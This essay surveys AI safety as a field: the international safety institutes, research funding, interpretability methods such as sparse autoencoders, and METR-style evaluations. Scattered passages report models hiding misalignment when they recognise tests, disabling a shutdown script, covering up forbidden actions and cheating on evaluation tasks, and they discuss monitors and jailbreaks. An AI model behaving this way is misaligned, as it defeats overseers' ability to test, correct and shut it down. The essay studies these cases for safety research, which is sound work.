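These bodies and their counterparts from Australia, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. The members had committed to promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI but had never agreed on what an institute should do. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison of the institutes by the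 think tank CFG, found that each government interpreted the commitment in its own way.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed it in a series of similar changes. Members may find a focus on measurement easier to share, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test. The network has since met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice in evaluation, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. If members adopt common methods, researchers will be able to compare results across countries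 more easily.

### The Alignment Project

An institute can influence a research field by hiring people, publishing tools that others adopt, and paying for research elsewhere. Several institutes use Inspect, the British institute's testing software. The largest example of outside funding is the Alignment Project, a fund the British institute launched in the summer of 2025. At the launch, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

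The fund offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and possible venture capital investment for researchers who wanted to start a company. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and announced a second round. The total was about £27 million, of which OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

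The average grant in the £27 million round was therefore about £450,000. If a university researcher costs £90,000 a year including overheads, the round would fund about 300 person-years of work, or half a year's work by everyone on McAleese's 2025 list of technical researchers. That is a lot for a first round, but Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, gave a similar amount ($36 million) to Redwood Research alone.

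The application process is also much more formal than the one Wentworth described for independent researchers in 2021. The Alignment Project is a public competition with a panel of expert advisers and a usual minimum grant of £50,000, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. This process suits a university group that can employ people and administer a contract better than it suits one person with an unusual idea.

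The call for proposals covered practical topics such as interpretability and the monitoring of AI systems, and also invited cognitive scientists and theorists from computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and cryptography. Few employers would naturally support this kind of theory, since it is unlikely to improve a company's next model, but a public fund can sustain it. The call shows only whom the fund hopes to attract. Judging whether it is drawing in other disciplines would require knowing how many grants went to people new to alignment, and how many of them stay in the field after their funding ends.

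The Alignment Project's website lists Canada's and Australia's institutes among its backers, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. This spreads the cost, but the British institute shares a fund with companies whose models it tests. OpenAI paid for about a fifth of the first round. The money goes to outside researchers, not the institute's testers, so the conflict of interest is mild. It would be more serious if the companies helped choose which projects to fund, or if the institute came to depend on them for later rounds.

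The institute has also run a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on protecting critical systems and preventing misuse, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and should do work that nobody else can. Judging proposals does take up experts' time, but a university project with a signed grant can continue even if the institute loses its access to new models.

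### How secure the institutes are

The British institute's main weakness is that it has no legal right to see a model and depends on AI companies' goodwill for access. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take that access for granted.

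Narayan has compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate, initially of four people, because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison fits the institute's expertise but not its powers, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills. Parliament could give the institute a similar right of access to models sold in Britain. But a company might respond by releasing its models there later than elsewhere, and the institute's work is most useful before release.

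The institutes also change with their governments. Labour renamed the British institute seven months after taking office, and the Trump administration renamed the American one in less than five. Both governments replaced the word "safety", but the consequences for research were very different. The British institute then funded alignment research on a larger scale than it had attempted under its old name, and a third prime minister gave it more money. The American centre lost two directors in four months and stopped publishing. An institute's budget, staff and publications are therefore better guides to what it does than its name.

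One likely reason for the difference is that the largest AI companies are American. An unfavourable test result from the American centre could embarrass firms that the White House wants to promote. Britain has few such firms to protect, and its expertise gives it influence. If this is right, the American centre will remain politically vulnerable under any administration that sees AI mainly as a contest with China.

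In June 2026 a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish. But the centre stopped publishing while it was open and funded, so other researchers would benefit much more from a law that also required it to publish.

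## Interpretability as a subfield

Interpretability is alignment's best candidate for a settled subfield. It already had large teams in 2022, and it is the largest topic in counts of safety papers at conferences. A subfield is settled when its members study the same objects, use the same tools, have their own venues, work from a common list of problems and call themselves by its name. By late 2026 interpretability had the tools, the venues, the people and a published list of problems, but its members disagreed about which objects to study and what the work was for. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped treating a complete explanation of a model as their main goal.

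### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. Many activations are the outputs of single units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model in terms of its parts, tried the obvious approach of finding out what each neuron responds to, but they kept finding "polysemantic" neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

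The usual explanation is superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines this as a network representing sparse features in nearly orthogonal directions, with more features than neurons. A feature here is a concept the model uses, such as "this text is in French", and it is sparse if most text doesn't involve it. A direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons.

A layer with 1,000 neurons can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. Features in those directions interfere slightly with one another, which does little harm if they rarely occur together. Each feature then involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features, so looking at one neuron reveals little. The same post warns that polysemantic neurons can have other causes, a point that became important again in 2026.

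### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to undo superposition. Its encoder takes a layer's activations and computes a strength for each of many features, setting most strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's strength and adds the results to rebuild the activations. An SAE has far more features than its layer has activations. For example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a layer with 3,584 activations.

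Nobody tells an SAE which features to look for. It finds them by minimising a loss over a large amount of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the layer's activations and x̂ is the rebuilt version, so the first term is the squared error. The second term adds a penalty of λ for every feature with a strength above zero. Early SAEs penalised the total strength of the features instead of their number, because the total is easier to optimise.

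In this example, a layer has two activations, (1.3, 1.6), and an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). λ is 0.1. The table compares three ways to describe the activations.

| Active features and strengths | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1.3, feature 2 at 1.6 | (1.3, 1.6) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Feature 1 at 0.1, feature 3 at 2.0 | (1.3, 1.6) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
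| Feature 3 at 2.06 | (1.236, 1.648) | 0.0064 | 0.1 | 0.1064 |

The last description has the lowest loss, so training pushes the SAE to activate a single feature. A single feature is easier to read than two numbers, but it drops the trace of feature 1 in the second row. A smaller λ would keep more detail and produce longer lists of features.

After training, a researcher or a language model looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for the feature. One way to check the label is to have a language model use it to predict how active the feature will be on new passages.

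### Why the method spread in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the evidence against interpreting neurons directly looked strong. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project from the same year found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, cites both figures. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered an alternative that did not require researchers to list concepts in advance.

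The method also kept working on frontier models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recall hoping that SAEs would lead to an interpretable representation of any activation. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thinks many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on a complete and accurate account of what a model computes.

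SAEs gave the subfield something close to a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, because they combined an impressive result with well-defined puzzles. Researchers could propose a new design and show that it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so other groups could study features without paying to train their own. But nobody knows a model's true features, so lower reconstruction error did not show that researchers understood the model any better.

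### People, tools and venues

In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still described mechanistic interpretability as a small field that was growing quite quickly. The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates 100 to 200 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for *Reverse engineering* and 30 to 60 for *Pragmatic interpretability*. The combined total is between a fifth and two-fifths of the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's list. The comparison is rough, because at least one researcher appears under both headings and the review may include people McAleese left out.

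Interpretability also attracts commercial interest. OpenAI talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Interpretability researchers share many of their tools. They study the same few families of open models, such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The nonprofit EleutherAI has also released Pythia, a suite of models with copies saved throughout training. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets anyone type in a sentence and see which of a model's features activate.

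Interpretability groups now build on each other's work quickly. In 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A forum post then proposed a change to make the lens more faithful in early layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) combined this change with a way to discard noisy data, and published the code, the trained lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Other researchers used the original lens to argue that neurons are readable after all.

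The subfield has its own meetings too. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, began in 2018. Two leading conferences, ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025, hosted workshops on mechanistic interpretability. In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability. In a discussion paper for that meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) referred to interpretability researchers as "all of us in the field" and wrote that they were used to scepticism and even dismissal.

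Conferences and journals publish many interpretability papers, but researchers conduct their main arguments about the subfield's direction elsewhere. Google DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders and its later change of strategy as forum posts, Anthropic announced its new priorities on its team's website, and Cammarata published his case for neurons as a web essay. Anthropic asks readers of its informal updates to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Publishing informally lets researchers report failures and half-finished ideas quickly, but other groups may base their plans on claims that no referee has checked.

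### A common list of problems

As late as 2024, newcomers had few textbook-style introductions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presented itself as the first comprehensive review and noted that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists. Two other reviews appeared around the same time.

The clearest sign of consolidation was *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which sets out the work remaining to improve the methods, apply them and deal with their social consequences. The paper appeared online in January and in a peer-reviewed journal in September. Its 29 authors came from about 20 institutions, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and several nonprofits. Kirchner and colleagues had to invent names for alignment's subfields in 2022, so a jointly written list of one subfield's problems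 was progress.

Researchers use the list. Smith and colleagues, for instance, refer readers to it for the known faults of SAEs. But it is broad enough that people with very different aims could write it together, including Neel Nanda, who helped lead Google DeepMind away from the goal of complete explanation later that year, Jack Lindsey, who announced Anthropic's new priorities in 2026, and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, who has since co-written a case for reading neurons directly. The paper shows that these researchers recognised the same problems as open, but not that they agreed on which to solve first.

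### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs were useful outside interpretability, so they tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards). They reasoned that if SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier based on a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns in its training data and should work better on unfamiliar requests.

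The training set had 4,046 examples, with another 1,014 held back to test performance on similar requests. A further 3,850 came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some examples were harmless requests that looked harmful, such as counting the words in a dangerous instruction. The team compared SAE features with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model.

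The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier based on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information, as in the small example above.

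SAEs did help the team discover that all the questions in an early version of the data were in the harmless group, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team removed such patterns before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe look better than it would have on the original data.

Other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets and found that simple baselines could do as well where SAEs had seemed better. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. Anthropic researchers, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse.

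Marks objected that the experiment actually tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe. A reader added that a probe is almost the ideal tool for finding a concept that researchers have already defined and labelled, whereas an SAE is meant to find the concepts the model itself uses, which may be slightly different.

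Smith and colleagues partly agreed. They admitted that they no longer knew whether even the best possible SAE should have won, and said this experiment alone would not have changed their plans. They gave more weight to the accumulated failures, since SAEs had also done poorly at removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and most of the successes came from narrow or artificial tasks. They concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and said their own team would give them lower priority. The evidence supports this judgment about priorities better than it would support a claim that SAEs don't work.

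### The pragmatic turn

The 2024 review defined mechanistic interpretability by its aim of specifying a network's entire computation, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they had abandoned this aim for a "pragmatic" approach. In this approach, a researcher starts with a real goal, such as detecting a model that schemes against its developers, and picks a measurable task on current models as a proxy for it. The researcher then tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

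Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler technique. In another case, Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

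Nanda and colleagues said that their approach was no longer really mechanistic interpretability, and that they didn't much care what their team was called. In a companion post, Google DeepMind researchers explained that interpretability was good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore stopped hoping to prove that a model was aligned and instead looked for evidence about particular incidents, such as whether a model that sabotaged some code had been scheming or confused.

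One critic replied that asking how each project will be useful steers researchers away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and say their own team disagrees about how many. But they think curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it. They recommend that researchers pause exploratory projects after a set time to check whether they have produced anything testable. This makes sense for a team that expects powerful AI soon, but it doesn't suit work on a theory that needs ten years to develop.

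### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had invested more than anyone in trying to explain models completely, so its change in priorities matters most. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

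The announcement confirmed a gradual change. By May 2026, Anthropic's web page for the team already contrasted its early work on mapping mechanisms with its growing focus on how real models think and behave. That month, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The method has the same structure as an SAE, with a written passage in place of the list of features.

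During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the tool's training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Most of Lindsey's reasons for the change concerned demand for interpretability. Claude models had taken part in cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the text may miss more. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were proving workable, while a complete account of its mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic already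 used such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Some of Anthropic's researchers still pursue the older goal of reading a network the way people read a computer program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) describes this "ambitious hope" and studies a one-layer model as a step towards it.

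### The case for full explanation

The main argument for completeness is that partial tools can find problems but can't show that none remain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of this argument in 2025. He wrote that developers discover jailbreaks only by trial and error, whereas people who could look inside a model might block all of them systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Marks doubts that completeness matters this much. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

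The strongest recent case that full explanation is feasible comes from Cammarata at Goodfire, who argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. When he and a colleague studied the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He now finds 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

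On his account, many neurons look polysemantic because they gradually extend a concept during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". If he is right, researchers don't need SAEs to untangle networks before studying them.

Other groups support parts of this argument:

- In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.
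- In November Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron that responds to questions about password-cracking software and about the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron helps the model produce the word "John", as in the program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. A researcher who looked only at what activates the neuron would call it polysemantic, because the two topics seem unrelated.

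The estimates of 1.7 and 90 per cent use different models, tools and standards, so the jump between them is not a measured improvement. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The writer also recalls that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Descriptions that fit neurons on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

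Even if every neuron were readable, explaining a model would still require knowing how its parts affect one another. Turner and colleagues point out that perfectly interpretable components can have strong connections that contribute nothing useful to the model's behaviour, which makes the overall computation hard to read. They assume that superposition is real, so Cammarata might dispute how serious the problem is.

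### The search for a common test

Despite their disagreement about aims, interpretability researchers still attend the same meetings, study the same open models and borrow one another's tools. However, they no longer share an object of study, as they briefly did with SAE features, and they do not agree on how to tell whether a method has succeeded. SAE researchers used reconstruction error, while Google DeepMind wants a method to beat simple alternatives at a useful task. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion to Cammarata's essay, judges descriptions of neurons partly by how well they predict when the neurons will fire.

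Auditing games come closest to a test that most of these researchers could accept. Marks and other researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams that didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can tell when an explanation is wrong, and teams with different methods can compete. The games can also show that a sophisticated method is unnecessary. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that on a later, automated version, AI agents with the text-translation tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed even without the training data.

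But finding one planted goal doesn't show that an auditor would have found everything else in the model, as supporters of full explanation want. Showing that would take a harder test, such as using descriptions written from ordinary text to predict a model's behaviour on deliberately strange prompts. Goodfire's descriptions already yield predictions of this general kind, so outside researchers could try such a test on open models now.

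## Evaluation as a subfield

Evaluators test what a model can do or tends to do. Their questions usually come from someone with a decision to make, such as a company about to release a model or a government worried about weapons, whereas interpretability researchers mostly choose their own. Kuhn thought that fields serving an outside need could organise themselves without a paradigm, and evaluation fits that description. By late 2026 it had specialist organisations, shared software and a custom of having outsiders test models before release. But its tests soon stopped being informative, because models became too capable for them within months and often recognised them as tests.

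### The specialist organisations

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started the testing group that became ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, which had three people on Larsen and Lifland's map. A later job advertisement from the group, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, lists its informal work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022 as the first independent safety evaluations. By December 2023 the group was called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and *METR is hiring!* (Barnes, 2023) advertised four positions.

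The group gained early influence by testing for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other servers and obtain more computing power. Companies then pledged to test for this in voluntary commitments to the White House, according to another of the group's advertisements, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*. The advertisement also credits the group with inspiring companies to build their own evaluation teams. That claim is harder to confirm because companies had their own reasons to test their models.

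Other specialists followed, including Apollo Research, which was not on the 2022 map and tests whether models scheme against their developers. The government institutes began adding their own testing teams in 2023. The British institute now has about three times as many technical staff as METR has total staff, though many of them do other work.

METR takes no money from frontier developers or their employees, but it accepts computing power from them, according to 金融界. It has had to raise its pay sharply to compete with them for staff. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000, and by 2026 it offered evaluation staff $286,000 to $503,000. Its president, Chris Painter, says these salaries are close to what companies pay, but METR has no shares to offer.

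### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators start with a threat, such as the possibility that a model could escape its developer's control, and work out which abilities the model would need. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists three for self-replication: obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), securing computing power, and creating copies. Evaluators then write tasks that require one of these abilities and have a checkable result.

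The next step is elicitation, or getting the model's best performance. A model that fails because of a clumsy setup may still be dangerous when someone uses it with a better one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff connect a model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its work on a task. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then run the model on a larger, separate set, so that they don't tailor the setup to the tasks they score.

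METR makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. The process takes at least one to two weeks, rather than the day it would take in theory, because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs before they finalize the score.

Most major developers now have a frontier safety policy for acting on evaluation results. METR helped propose this kind of document, which links levels of capability or risk to the safeguards a company will use. Test scores are not always enough to determine the level. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the thresholds Anthropic had set for ruling out a higher level of danger by automated tests, so the company also relied on a survey of employees who used the model heavily, and released it.

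METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows both the value and the limits of evaluation. METR (2026) found that the model cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR gave OpenAI its findings before the release, 金融界 reports, but they did not prevent it. In July the model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. One case can't establish that such tests predict real behaviour, but this test detected a tendency that mattered later.

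### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the subfield's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. It doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

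The version of the task suite that METR used for most of 2026 has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

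METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's passes and failures. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and an illustrative β of 0.6 gives these predictions:

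| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The task length for 80 per cent success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In this example it is 71 minutes, about a tenth of the 12-hour horizon for 50 per cent success. A manager who needs reliable work would care more about the 80 per cent figure.

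The curve also hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown quickly. METR added Opus 4.5 to its list in December 2025 with a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

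METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. In January METR (2026) revised its task suite and lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The November report put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

### How far to trust the number

METR publishes its analysis code and results, so outsiders can redo the statistics. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

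METR's own checks, however, mostly suggested that its time horizon estimates were too high. Its longest tasks probably take less time than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One rough correction lowered the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent reduction.

The choice of curve can also cause better results to lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve and lengthen the estimated horizon.

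A handful of tasks can affect a model's measured horizon as much as the statistics do. About 15 per cent of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from five machine-learning research problems that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems. Keeping most tasks private helps keep them out of training data, but it also makes METR's tasks harder for outsiders to check than its calculations.

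Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that equal steps in human time are equal steps in difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The smooth trend on METR's chart partly depends on using human time as the scale.

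In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) describes a gap far larger than any of these corrections. He compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

The comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks. Naam derived his 26.7 hours from another index of AI ability, not from METR's tests. Some real requests may also be impossible or unclear, and if a fifth of them were, no model could complete more than 80 per cent of them, whatever their length. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messy tasks, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. METR doesn't present its chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an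 office, and Naam's figures are a good reason not to read it as one.

Technology optimists cite METR's graph as evidence that human-level AI is close, and people worried about safety cite it as evidence of approaching disaster, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The AI 2027 forecasters called it the best benchmark available for predicting very capable AI, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes. The graph therefore gives evaluation a common reference point, but its users often think it measures something it doesn't.

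### Shared tools and customs

The British institute's Inspect is the subfield's main piece of shared software. An Inspect test separates the problems, the procedure for running a model on them, and the scoring rule, so another team can change the model or the scaffold and reuse the rest. METR says it has contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1. Common standards matter because a score means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

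The reports that frontier developers publish with their models are long, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 covers AI research tasks as late as page 184. Evaluators publish much of their work on their websites, and METR separates its research posts from "notes", which go through less review. Conferences play a smaller part, and few of their safety papers are mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities.

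Evaluators have a less settled list of problems than interpretability researchers do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* divides evaluation into 12 agendas and lists 183 papers across them. The largest is red-teaming, with 57 papers, and the smallest is self-replication, with three. Some agendas overlap. The review lists deception, scheming and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) separately, although it describes scheming as a form of deception and gives sandbagging as an example of it. The agendas follow the dangers people worry about, so two groups working on the same agenda may share no methods.

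Testing by outsiders before release has changed more than any other practice since 2022. METR says it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that it works with the British institute and the European AI Office. When it tested GPT-5 in 2025, it also obtained OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" meant to show whether the test results might be misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

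Coverage is still patchy. In May 2026 METR had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the best models. Google's Gemini 2.5 seems to have had no outside tests before its release in 2025.

### What the law requires

Most outside testing is voluntary, and the company sets the terms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR stated this at the top of the summary, so readers can take it into account, but they can't tell from that statement whether OpenAI asked for changes.

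The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. In the United States, legislators have focused on outside audits. Illinois passed the first requirement for such audits in July 2026, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). The auditors check whether a company has kept its own promises, so a company that makes few promises faces little scrutiny. New York dropped an audit clause from its AI law before the governor signed it.

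Two stronger proposals had not become law by mid-November. A Massachusetts bill would require a yearly audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. In Congress, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, as well as whether the developers follow them. Irwin thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress.

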